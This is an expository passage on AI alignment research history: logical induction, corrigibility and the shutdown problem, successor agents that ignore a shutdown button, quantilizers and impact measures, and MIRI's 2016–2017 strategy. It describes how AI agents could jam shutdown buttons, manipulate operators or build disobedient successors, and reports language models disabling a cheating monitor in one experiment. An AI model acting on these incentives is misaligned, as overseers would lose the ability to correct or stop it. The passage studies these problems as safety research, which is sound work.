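Work on the problem was slow partly because nobody knew what would count as a solution. Researchers listed properties that a good reasoner should have and tried to satisfy several at once. Two MIRI papers in early 2016 each described a method that satisfied one. *Inductive Coherence* showed how to assign probabilities that respect logical relationships, so that if two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* showed how to learn from patterns, so that a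 reasoner who has seen many digits of pi considers a distant digit as likely to be a 5 as a 3.

Open Philanthropy, which was considering a grant to MIRI, had experts review both papers. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that neither was very compelling alone. The interesting discovery was that the simple methods for achieving the two properties did not fit together. Attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

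The new theory started from an old defence of probability theory. Suppose people must treat their probabilities as prices, so that anyone who assigns 60% to a statement must be willing to buy or sell a 60-cent share that pays $1 if the statement is true. If their prices break the rules of probability, an opponent can offer them a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses them money whatever happens. For mathematical statements this standard is impossibly strict. An opponent who has computed the 87,653rd digit of pi can take money from anyone who hasn't and who prices "the digit is odd" at 50 cents.

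Garrabrant and colleagues kept the betting test but relaxed it in two ways. They considered only opponents whose strategies a computer can work out fairly quickly, and they counted a reasoner as irrational only if such an opponent could win an unlimited amount while risking a limited amount.

In the logical induction model, a theorem prover adds newly proved statements to a list each day. For example, by day n the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. On day n, the reasoner sets a price for every statement φ, written Pₙ(φ). A "trader" is a program that places orders at these prices. It is efficiently computable if the number of steps it needs to prepare its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

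Suppose φ and its negation, ¬φ, are each priced at $0.60. A trader can sell one share of each and receive $1.20. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the trader pays out $1.00 and keeps $0.20. The profit is the same whichever statement is true and whatever φ is about. If both prices were $0.40, the trader would buy one share of each for $0.80 and collect $1.00.

The reasoner is irrational by this standard if it keeps making the same mistake, but not if it loses 20 cents once. Let gₙ be the amount by which Pₙ(φ) + Pₙ(¬φ) exceeds 1, and suppose a trader sells gₙ shares of each statement every day, or buys |gₙ| shares of each when gₙ is negative. Its profit for the day is gₙ². At prices of $0.60 and $0.60, it sells a fifth of a share of each and makes 4 cents. This trader never loses money, so if the gap stays at 0.2, or keeps returning to 0.2 forever, its total profit grows without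 limit. To avoid being exploited this way, the reasoner must let the gap shrink towards zero, even if nobody ever proves or disproves φ.

Most trades are riskier, and the definition must also value shares in statements that are still undecided. Garrabrant and colleagues considered every way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems on the list and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". For example, a trader might pay $5 for ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents. If the theorem prover then shows that at least one of φ and ψ is true, the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling. The trader is at least $5 ahead, even if the prover never settles either statement.

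A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all the labellings still possible on each day, is bounded below but not above. The **logical induction criterion** is that no efficiently computable (polynomial-time) trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner that meets this criterion a "logical inductor". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, explains that polynomial time is a convenient choice but not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit on the traders would allow a faster reasoner that recognises fewer patterns.

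### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that computable logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day, their algorithm sets prices as follows:

1. It goes through a list that includes every efficiently computable trader. It can produce this list by pairing every possible program with every possible time limit, and ignoring a program's orders on any day when the program runs out of time. Trader number k joins the market on day k, so only finitely many are active at once.
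2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy with a budget of $b scales down its orders so that it can never be more than $b behind.
3. It combines the copies into one "trading firm", in which the copy of trader k with budget b has a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. With these weights, the firm can never be more than $2 behind. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too, and the firm would receive a fixed share of that copy's unlimited profit.
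4. It chooses prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true.

The firm's gains over all days therefore total less than $1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. Since the firm cannot exploit the market, no trader on the list can either.

Choosing the prices looks circular, because they depend on the firm's orders, which in turn depend on the prices. Suppose a rule raises the price of everything the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of everything it wants to sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. If this adjustment is continuous, then by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot make a profit. The algorithm finds prices close enough to these by trying one list of prices after another.

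The method works only if traders change their orders gradually as prices change. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought shares in it at any price below 50 cents and sold them at 50 cents or above, no price would balance the market. A trader who shifts gradually from buying to selling must do neither at some price, and that price balances the market.

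### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted in a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others followed. Many of the proofs show that if the prices lacked the property, some trader could make unlimited money.

For example, the price of every statement eventually settles. If a price kept moving between less than 40 cents and more than 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, gaining more than 20 cents a share each time. The final prices obey standard probability theory, with every theorem at 1 and every disprovable statement at 0. A logical inductor therefore approaches logical omniscience over unlimited time instead of starting with it.

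A far simpler reasoner than a logical inductor could eventually become certain of every theorem by giving each statement a probability of 0 until a proof appears and 1 afterwards. Becoming confident in theorems before they are proved is harder. Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, although their proofs may be enormously long. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that Pₙ(φₙ), the probability a logical inductor gives the nth theorem on day n, approaches 1. The inductor therefore learns to be nearly sure of the nth theorem by day n, even if the theorem prover will not reach it for a million years. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying the underpriced theorems and waiting for the proofs.

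"Logical Induction" compares a logical inductor to G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas. After enough of them have turned out to be right, Hardy has good reason to believe the next one before seeing a proof. Similarly, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. A logical inductor learns to expect one of these three outputs on the nth input by day n, long before anyone could finish running the program. It also learns to give the three outputs probabilities that add up to about 1, even when it cannot tell which will occur.

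When a sequence has no pattern that an efficient strategy can find, the reasoner learns the overall frequency. If distant digits of pi are hard to predict, it eventually assigns about 10% probability to each claim that such a digit is a 7.

A logical inductor is also well calibrated, in a limited sense. Among the statements in a sequence to which it assigns a probability of about 80%, about 80% are true, provided that this proportion settles down in the long run. It may not, as Garrabrant and colleagues showed with an example. They imagined blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more statements, where a digit of pi that the reasoner cannot predict determines whether all the statements in a block are true or all are false. The right probability for each statement is 50%, but after a block of a billion true statements the reasoner's record looks badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues could rule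 out a lasting bias in such cases only where the reasoner can learn how its earlier predictions in the sequence turned out before making the next one.

Statements that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove end up with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. A trader can enforce this by buying one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1, but if the price fell to zero it would own unlimited shares in a statement that might still be true. A related theorem shows that a logical inductor gives a positive probability to any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, including infinite sets such as the axioms of Peano arithmetic. According to Soares, some earlier methods treated the infinitely many axioms as independent, and therefore gave them no chance of all being true together.

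### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A logical inductor gradually learns what its own prices are, and it can compute probabilities about its own probabilities. Christiano's earlier proof gave no way to do this second thing. For a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents, the price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, and gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

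A logical inductor also learns to trust what it will believe later. Roughly, for any probability p:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

The symbol ≳ here means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero". For example, a reasoner may now consider φ unlikely. If asked how likely φ would be if its future self assigned it more than 95%, it will still answer "at least about 95%", because it expects its future self to change its mind for good reasons. Its present probability for a statement also approaches the average probability it expects to assign later, so it does not expect further thought to raise or lower its estimate on average.

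The logical inductor's self-trust is a probabilistic counterpart of the general trust in its own proofs that Löb's theorem denies to a proof-based agent. It avoids the problem by being slightly imprecise. Let φ be the sentence "tomorrow I will assign φ a probability below 0.5". If the reasoner learns that tomorrow's probability will be exactly 0.5, it should conclude that φ is false, so complete trust in its future self would be a mistake. The theorem therefore uses a blurred threshold, so that a later probability just above p counts only in part. If the reasoner learns only that tomorrow's probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns φ a probability of about 0.5.

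The reasoner develops a similar trust in its axioms. It comes to expect that no proof in Peano arithmetic of up to a trillion symbols, or any other computable length, will end in a contradiction, but it never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

These theorems are encouraging but incomplete for an AI that builds successors. They concern a single reasoner that keeps running the same algorithm with more time and more theorems. The reasoner has no goals and takes no actions, so the theorems do not show when an agent should approve a successor with a different design. Garrabrant and colleagues thought the exact kind of self-trust they had achieved deserved its own paper.

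### What it leaves unsolved

Nearly all of these guarantees hold only in the long run. The reasoner learns each pattern after some finite number of days, but Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can calculate in general how many. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any price level below $1, such as 99 cents, and name a day after which the theorem's price would always be above that level. To find out whether a statement φ is provable, one could then search for a proof of φ while watching its price. If φ is provable, the search will eventually find the proof. If φ is not provable, its price settles somewhere below $1, so it will eventually be below one of these levels after the day named for that level. This procedure would therefore always determine whether a statement is provable, which is known to be impossible.

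A logical inductor can also make any finite number of terrible mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues gave the example of one that sets every price to zero on day 23. It still meets the criterion, because no trader can earn unlimited profits from a single day.

The algorithm is far too slow to use. Every day it simulates a growing number of traders and searches for suitable prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues described its running time as "abysmal" and never intended it for practical use. They compared it to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of predicting observations that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simpler ones. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but statisticians widely use its basic idea of consulting many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones. The researchers hoped that logical induction would similarly lead to useful methods.

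The algorithm also cannot choose which mathematical questions to work on. It updates its prices as theorems and traders arrive, and cannot set aside the twin prime conjecture when its operators urgently need to know whether a molecule is stable. Savage had asked in 1967 for a version of probability theory that accounted for the time and effort thinking takes, and logical induction does not provide one. For an AI with a month to complete a task, choosing which calculations to do could matter as much as guessing the results of the others well.

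### What the result offers a limited system

MIRI did not expect anyone to install the algorithm in an AI. In his 2016 comments to Open Philanthropy, Soares wrote that practical advanced AI systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". MIRI studied probabilities for logical sentences because mathematicians already had good tools for expressing claims about computer programs as logical sentences. It aimed to help people design systems whose reasoning they could understand in a principled way. Soares considered reliable abstract reasoning a crucial part of alignment and doubted that people could achieve it without such understanding.

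Soares agreed with Open Philanthropy's advisers that, by default, people would probably not have this understanding of the first AI systems smarter than humans. He thought he and the advisers disagreed about how hard it would be to align such systems without it, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

Soares thought the theory was needed for both autonomous agents and tools that people direct, even if real systems would rely on rules of thumb. He argued that a rule of thumb probably will not work well if it approximates an ideal that would not work. This gives designers a reason to study the ideal, but not a conclusive one, because a rule of thumb can work well in a narrow setting even if nobody has identified an ideal behind it.

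Another of his concerns applies directly to limited systems. An advanced AI has an incentive to correct flaws in its own reasoning, because better reasoning helps with almost any goal. If a safety measure works only because of a particular flaw in the AI's reasoning, it may stop working as the AI improves. A designer who knows what good reasoning looks like is more likely to notice that a safety measure depends on such a flaw.

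Yudkowsky expected even less of the mathematics to carry over directly. In an email that Soares included with his comments, Yudkowsky predicted that a safe AI's techniques would "probably have very simple cores" and that real systems would not use the complicated parts of MIRI's results. In logical induction, the simple core might be the idea of judging a reasoner by whether an efficient strategy can keep profiting from its mistakes.

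All of this concerns what designers should understand. A stronger view is that a safe AI should itself satisfy the logical induction criterion while running some other, faster algorithm. The definition allows this because it refers only to the prices, not to how the reasoner arrives at them. Garrabrant and colleagues made the more modest claim that scientists would find it easier to build reliable systems if they could relate practical methods to an ideal known to behave well.

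Taken literally, the stronger requirement does not constrain a machine that does one job and then stops. Changing the prices on a finite number of days never affects whether a reasoner is a logical inductor, so any finite record of guesses could be the start of a logical inductor's record. An AI could spend a month assigning 99% to false claims about its nanomachines without violating the criterion.

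The requirement would need numbers to be useful. For instance, a builder might ask that no trader from a specified class be able to turn $1 of risk into more than $10 within a month by betting on the statements that matter for the task. Garrabrant and colleagues left open how quickly a logical inductor could learn with a given amount of computing power, so their theorems do not show whether any practical system could meet such a standard.

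The guarantees about bias would also be a poor fit for a pivotal act, because they depend on long sequences of similar predictions and on learning how the earlier ones turned out. An AI could get this feedback on many small parts of its task, such as whether a particular molecule folds as expected, but not on whether the whole plan will work, because it would carry out the plan only once.

Logical induction showed that a computable reasoner can make sensible guesses about unproved mathematics, and about its own future beliefs, without falling into paradox. But the theorems are not evidence that a team unaware of them would fail to build a reliable task AGI. Soares based that claim on his judgement that alignment would be very hard without a principled understanding of how the AI reasons.

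## 2014–2016: Whether a limited system would keep its own limits

Builders need an AI's limits to stay in force even if they never let it rewrite itself. An AI might remove a limit, find a way around it, or leave it out of something it builds. Suppose a task AGI with a working shutdown button is given the job of building nanomachines, and it writes the software that controls them. If that software doesn't respond to the button, pressing it will stop the AI but not the nanomachines.

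In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave this problem a mathematical form. They called an AI "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, and tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other systems. They thought failing to make an AI corrigible would be reason enough to abandon a project.

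An AI with almost any goal can expect to achieve more of it by staying switched on and keeping that goal. Programmers could add penalties for deception or for blocking the button, but the AI would then have a reason to look for tricks the penalties do not cover. Soares and colleagues compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted a design that gives the AI no incentive to deceive its programmers or block the button.

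### The shutdown button

Their model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent chooses its actions to maximize the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into a single function U that meets five conditions:

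1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 100 and there is a 10% chance that someone will press the button. If shutting down is worth 0, the agent expects 90, so it would give up 5 to jam the button and be sure of 95. If shutting down is worth 200, the agent expects 110 and would give up 5 to have the button pressed for certain. If it could not reach the button, it might do something harmful to make people press it.

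Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends giving an AI the goal of being shut down, partly because such an AI would turn itself off if it could escape human control. Goldstein considers manipulation less dangerous than Soares and colleagues did.

Soares and colleagues instead examined a way to make the agent indifferent to the button. The idea came from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but an indifferent one would have no reason to. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a more ambitious aim, a "reflectively consistent off-switch" that the AI would choose to keep even when it can modify itself.

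The version that Soares and colleagues analysed adds a correction, f, to the value of shutting down. If a₁ is the agent's first action, then:

- U = U_N if nobody presses the button
- U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody presses it
- f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

Here E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] is the average value of U_N that the agent expects after taking action a₁ if nobody presses the button, and E[U_S | pressed; a₁] is the average value of U_S that it expects if somebody does. When somebody presses the button, the agent expects E[U_S | pressed; a₁] + f(a₁). The two U_S terms cancel, so the agent expects E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] whether or not somebody presses the button.

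The probability that someone will press the button no longer affects the agent's expected utility, so the agent will not give up any utility to change it. The agent still shuts down when asked, because f is fixed by then and the agent can gain more only by doing what U_S rewards.

### A successor that costs one unit less

Soares and colleagues then imagined the indifferent agent running a construction project and writing the software for its heavy machinery. The agent can write a controller that safely halts the machinery when someone presses the button, or one that ignores the button and is one unit cheaper. If someone presses the button and the machinery keeps running, the loss under U_S is 1,000.

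| | Obedient controller | Cheaper controller |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| U_S if somebody presses it | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 99 | 1,100 |
| U_S + f | 99 | 100 |

The agent chooses the cheaper controller because it is worth 100 whether or not anyone presses the button, while the obedient one is worth 99. The correction compensates the agent for the entire loss of 1,000, and would do the same for a loss of a billion. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent makes this choice however small the saving and however great the harm. The agent would be equally unwilling to give up any value to preserve its shutdown behaviour when it started new processes or rewrote its own code.

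Without the correction, and with a 10% chance of a button press, the obedient controller would be worth 89.1 and the other −10. The agent would therefore build the obedient one, but it would also have a reason to jam the button, and the correction removes both incentives.

A different formula might avoid this, but the fourth and fifth conditions are in tension. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximizer until someone presses the button will take any saving that increases U_N. The designers therefore have to decide how many resources the agent should devote to keeping its successors obedient. It shouldn't devote as many as possible, because it might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. Another of Armstrong's versions of indifference avoids the problem with successors, but it makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

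The formula that Soares and colleagues analysed also leads to strange gambles. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But if the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula values this plan at 10. Similarly, an agent carrying out a dangerous project could take an extreme risk and arrange to be shut down if it failed. If it could not reach the button, it might commit itself to destructive action after any disappointing result, so that people would press the button.

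### Limits on effort, impact and concepts

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed several kinds of limits besides a shutdown button. One example was an AI that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators might approve of a plan to rent computers for the search, but not of one to fill the world with robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere. Mild optimization, impact measures and conservative concepts, three of the paper's research topics, were ways to make an AI prefer the modest plan.

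They mostly discussed how to define these limits. Whether an AI would keep a limit depends on how it compares plans. If a plan that drops the limit scores at least as well as one that keeps it, the AI has no reason of its own to keep the limit.

**Mild optimization** means achieving a goal well enough and then stopping. An AI told to make 1,000 paperclips should not use every resource it can find to become more certain that it has counted them correctly. Satisficing, which means accepting the first plan that meets a set threshold, is a poor way to get mild optimization because a satisficer might build a maximizer and because the first plan it accepts may already be extreme. If the threshold is a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips, a plan to make as many as physically possible would meet it.

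Taylor's alternative is a "quantilizer". It starts from a distribution of possible actions, such as the actions people might take, ranks them by their chance of success, and picks at random from the top 1%. This makes any particular action at most 100 times as likely as it was in the original distribution. If one in a million of the original actions would create an unrestricted optimizer, each choice the quantilizer makes has at most a one in 10,000 chance of creating one.

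A quantilizer would therefore probably keep its mildness through a single choice, but the risk of losing it could reach almost 10% over 1,000 independent choices. It also needs a starting distribution in which the top 1% of actions are safe and effective enough for the task. Such a distribution may be hard to find for a pivotal act, since nobody has performed one.

**Impact measures** penalize side effects. One proposal compares a few important features of the world in the future the AI expects if it carries out its plan and the future it expects if it follows a do-nothing policy. This gives the AI a reason to preserve its restraint, because the damage done by an unrestricted successor would count against the plan to build it. But the AI has to foresee the damage, which is difficult if the successor is more capable than the AI that builds it, and the damage has to affect the chosen features.

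The penalty can also discourage effects that people want. An AI that builds a house for a family might lower its impact by keeping them from moving in. Taylor and colleagues suggested exempting effects that follow from achieving the goal, such as the family having somewhere to live. A pivotal act would need a very large exemption, because its purpose is to change what everyone else can do with AI.

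**Conservative concepts** exclude strange cases that fit a description. If programmers show an AI 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, it might learn a definition that includes screwdrivers too tiny to use, which are cheap to make. A conservative concept would include only fairly typical screwdrivers. An AI whose goal is to make such screwdrivers has a reason to give its successors the same concept, since a successor with a looser one would make objects that the AI does not count as screwdrivers. But the concept restricts only the product, so unless the AI also has a conservative concept of acceptable methods, it can make ordinary screwdrivers by building an unrestricted AI to run the factory.

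Taylor and colleagues recognized that mildness depended on another problem on their list, removing an AI's incentives to gain resources and protect itself. If the AI would not modify itself or use outside machines to do its thinking, its builders could adjust its abilities until it was just capable enough for the job. Otherwise it might acquire more computing power and stop being mild. Taylor and colleagues knew of no general solution.

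### One task or many rounds of redesign

These examples support the requirement that an AI not undo a limit during its task. The construction agent chooses between two controllers only once, and one wrong choice is enough to leave the machinery out of control. A task AGI could face the same choice on its first job.

They do not show that the limit must survive a long series of redesigns. That requirement rests on the earlier argument that small risks accumulate over many rewrites. Keeping a limit through one task is easier. If the construction agent lost 5 units for building any machine that ignored the button, it would choose the obedient controller whenever the other controller saved less than 5. The penalty would be enough for a job where no larger saving was available. Over thousands of redesigns, the AI would be more likely to find a saving of 6, and a successor without the penalty would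 have no reason to restore it.

The result about indifference is also narrow, applying only to agents that maximize expected utility with a particular formula. Soares and colleagues studied the shutdown button as a toy model and did not expect to attach one to a real machine. They suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization. Their proof shows that a reasonable-looking way to make an agent accept shutdown can fail to ensure that the machines it builds accept shutdown too.

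For a single task, the operators may not need the AI to care about the limit. They could write the control software themselves, or inspect the AI's version and refuse to run it if it lacked a shutdown command. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to rely on restraining an AI that wanted to resist, because a smarter-than-human AI might get around restrictions that looked solid. The operators could probably check a crane's controller, but they might be unable to check the design of a nanomachine that only the AI understands. In that case, they would need the AI itself to value the limit.

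### Newer designs

Recent designs have made progress on shutdown, but the successor problem is still difficult. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which shutdown comes at the same time. Suppose an agent values only paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and has a 10% chance of staying on long enough to make two more. If it resists, it makes none at first but has a 90% chance of staying on and making two. An ordinary agent resists, because it expects 1.8 paperclips instead of 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. It allows shutdown because doing so gives one paperclip instead of none if shutdown comes early, and three instead of two if it comes late.

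Thornley proves that such an agent, if it is also competent in certain ways, never resists shutdown when, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for every length of time and better for some. Thornley argues that this condition almost always holds, because resisting uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal.

But in the construction example, preserving the shutdown command leaves the agent one unit worse off however long it stays on, so Thornley's agent would choose the controller that ignores the button unless it had some other reason to dislike such controllers. Thornley discusses successors separately, without a proof. The easiest way for an AI to make a new agent is to copy itself, and the copy would accept shutdown too. Making a capable agent that resisted shutdown would probably require a new training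 process. People could watch for that, and the AI would face an alignment problem of its own. This argument is reasonable for successors that are trained AI systems, but it does not apply to machinery that runs on ordinary software.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested a training method for this kind of agent. The method penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. In small grid worlds, agents learned to vary the length while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in the time available.

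Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this can waste a great deal of value. An agent that can press a button to extend a two-step game to five steps will choose the short game about half the time, no matter how many coins it could collect in the longer one.

Thornley expects capable agents to be less wasteful because they are never certain how long they will stay on. They can invest, such as by giving up $1 now for $3 later, but they ignore how likely each length of time is. If the later payment were $1.50, an agent that gave both lengths equal weight would take the $1 now, even with a 99% chance of staying on to collect the $1.50. Its builders could correct this by training it to give longer periods more weight.

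Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a way to alter nearly any goal so that an AI accepts changes, including shutdown. With each action, the AI can accept or reject changes to itself, and rejecting them costs nothing. The AI then considers only an immediate score:

score = Q(action, rejecting changes) + δ if it accepts changes

Q is the total reward the AI predicts under its original goal if it takes the action and rejects changes, and δ is a small bonus. Spending effort to jam a shutdown button lowers Q, because the AI could simply reject the shutdown instead. But accepting the shutdown gives the same Q plus δ, so the AI does the job directly and accepts shutdown if asked.

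This basic version would still choose the cheaper controller. Hudson therefore lets the AI reject changes to any agents it creates as well, and penalizes it for creating agents that would not accept changes or pass this property on. The penalty is larger than the greatest possible difference in value between two actions, so no saving can outweigh it. Hudson proves that each agent then passes the property on to the agents it creates.

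The proof assumes a known list of every action that creates an agent without the property. Hudson leaves a full definition of such actions to future work, and suggests that for now the list could consist of training a neural network on a goal that resists changes. Building a crane controller that ignores the button would not be on that list. If the AI were unsure whether building a particular controller belonged there, its builders would again have to decide how much effort it should put into finding out.

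Hudson also tested the basic idea on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. They disabled the monitor 73% of the time when told they could, and 1% of the time when the prompt described the altered goal. The experiment did not involve successors.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five scores: for deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. It weights them so that success at the task can never make up for a safety violation. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability of failure over many rounds, even if the AI has learned the scores imperfectly and can create other agents. But the proof assumes that every new agent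 inherits the five scores, which is what a solution to the successor problem would have to achieve.

The theorem's conditions also require the AI to give future rounds very little weight. Let γ be the weight it gives to each round relative to the one before, and let M be the largest total score possible in one round. Nayebi requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), but the margin for avoiding irreversible effects is always less than M/4, so γ must be below 1/9. The limit on the probability of failure then loosens by a factor of more than nine with each added round, so it guarantees little over a long project unless the errors in the learned scores are extremely small.

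Another of Nayebi's results implies that systems with short tasks are easier to check. No program can determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever violate these safety conditions. Someone could design an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually stops, and no general method can predict whether a program will stop. But there is an efficient test for whether an agent will violate the conditions within a limited number of steps.

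*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also questions whether shutdown is as hard as these designs suggest. Thorstad considers only whether an AI would accept shutdown when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and sets aside whether it would preserve its safety measures. In Thorstad's view, the theorems that predict resistance need strong extra assumptions. One theorem assumes that an AI is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, which would imply that an AI that had learned not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino one. Another assumes that the AI cares only about the results of interfering with the shutdown button, not about whether it has interfered. Thorstad replies that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be disastrous, and that an AI with some concern for people's wishes would take it seriously.

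Such an AI might also spend the extra unit on the obedient controller, because it would know its operators wanted one. Taylor and colleagues had considered a related approach, in which an AI is careful with people because it is unsure what they want. They warned that the dangerous incentives would return if the AI became confident of a wrong answer. For example, an AI convinced that people value only the sensation of pleasure might try to put as many people as possible on opiates. Its operators would then need the shutdown button most, but the AI might see no reason to make its machines obey the button.

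## 2015–2017: The argument that even a limited system needed the theory

For more than a decade, MIRI's central idea was a Friendly AI that would pursue humanity's values on its own. In Yudkowsky's best-known version of this goal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on the answer. When MIRI turned to the smaller goal of building a limited system, it kept working on the same theoretical problems and needed a new argument for doing so.

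### From a Sovereign to a minimal aligned AGI

MIRI's 2013 mission statement still allowed for MIRI to build a smarter-than-human AI itself "as necessary". People who followed MIRI disagree about how serious this plan was and when it ended. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, wrote that MIRI gave it up mainly because of new evidence about how hard alignment was. In the discussion, one commenter recalled an intentional switch in about 2016 to a minimal, corrigible AI that would do science and engineering and stabilize the world. Another, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years, remembered that the plan throughout was to make technical progress, build a research field and improve the judgement of the people who would make the important decisions.

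MIRI's public statements did change in 2016. In May, MIRI (2016) announced that half of its team would study what to do if techniques like those of current machine learning produced AGI. Much of this work aimed to improve the theory of task AI, which MIRI contrasted with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "sovereign AI". Slides for an August workshop, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), described the goal as knowing how to train smarter-than-human AI "to perform large, useful tasks in the world". Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses the deliberately silly example of an AI that people can safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI must not paint everything else pink in case some of it counts as a car, or build a second AI that paints the cars and then fills the universe with pink ones. It should also ask its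 users before developing any new technology for the job.

By September, MIRI (2016) was describing two stages. People would first solve "a weak version of the alignment problem" for systems just capable enough to help prevent AI accidents and misuse. They could solve the full problem, for highly autonomous AI, much later and without hurrying.

The other half of MIRI's research time still went to agent foundations. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) defended this by saying that alignment would be "a much more difficult task", though not an impossible one, without a basic theory of reliable reasoning and decision-making. The announcement divided the research topics between "high reliability", which included logical uncertainty, decision theory and Vingean reflection, and "error tolerance", which included mild optimization, impact measures and most of the other limits for a task AI.

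MIRI gave Vingean reflection a lower priority in 2016, but not because its target had changed. In its August strategy update, MIRI (2016) said it had seen no major theoretical breakthrough on the problem since late 2012 and was less confident of finding easy progress until logical uncertainty or decision theory advanced. In an online question session in October (MIRI, 2016), Soares said the strategy had not changed much and named the same big open problems as a year earlier, including reasoning under logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter reasoners.

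The fullest statement of the new target came in December 2017, in a "Strategic background" that MIRI (2017) included in its fundraising appeal. It reasons backwards from a good long-run future:

- To reach such a future, people need a stable period in which to work out what they want and solve the full alignment problem.
- Before that, somebody has to end the "acute risk period", in which AGI could cause a catastrophe at any time. MIRI expected people to make terrible mistakes if they took irreversible decisions under that pressure.
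- Ending the period will take some new technology. The likeliest way to get it soon enough is to have task AGIs automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.
- Somebody must therefore build a minimal aligned AGI, with only the capabilities needed for those tasks.
- The project that builds it needs a large enough lead over its competitors to spend time on safety. It also needs "a strong white-boxed system understanding", which means knowing what problems each part of the system is solving and how the parts interact.
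- To make that possible, leading researchers must steer towards kinds of AI that people can understand and align. MIRI did not expect most approaches to be alignable afterwards without years of delay.

MIRI placed its own research at the last of these steps. Rob Bensinger later corrected two misreadings of the list in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. Some readers had taken it for MIRI's own plan, when it described how a good outcome would most plausibly come about, whoever built the AGI. Others had read "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned", and thought MIRI was recommending a weak system as a substitute for careful safety work. Bensinger explained that developers should both limit the system's capabilities and do careful safety work. Each extra capability adds difficulty and new ways to fail, but a good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turns out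 much smarter than intended.

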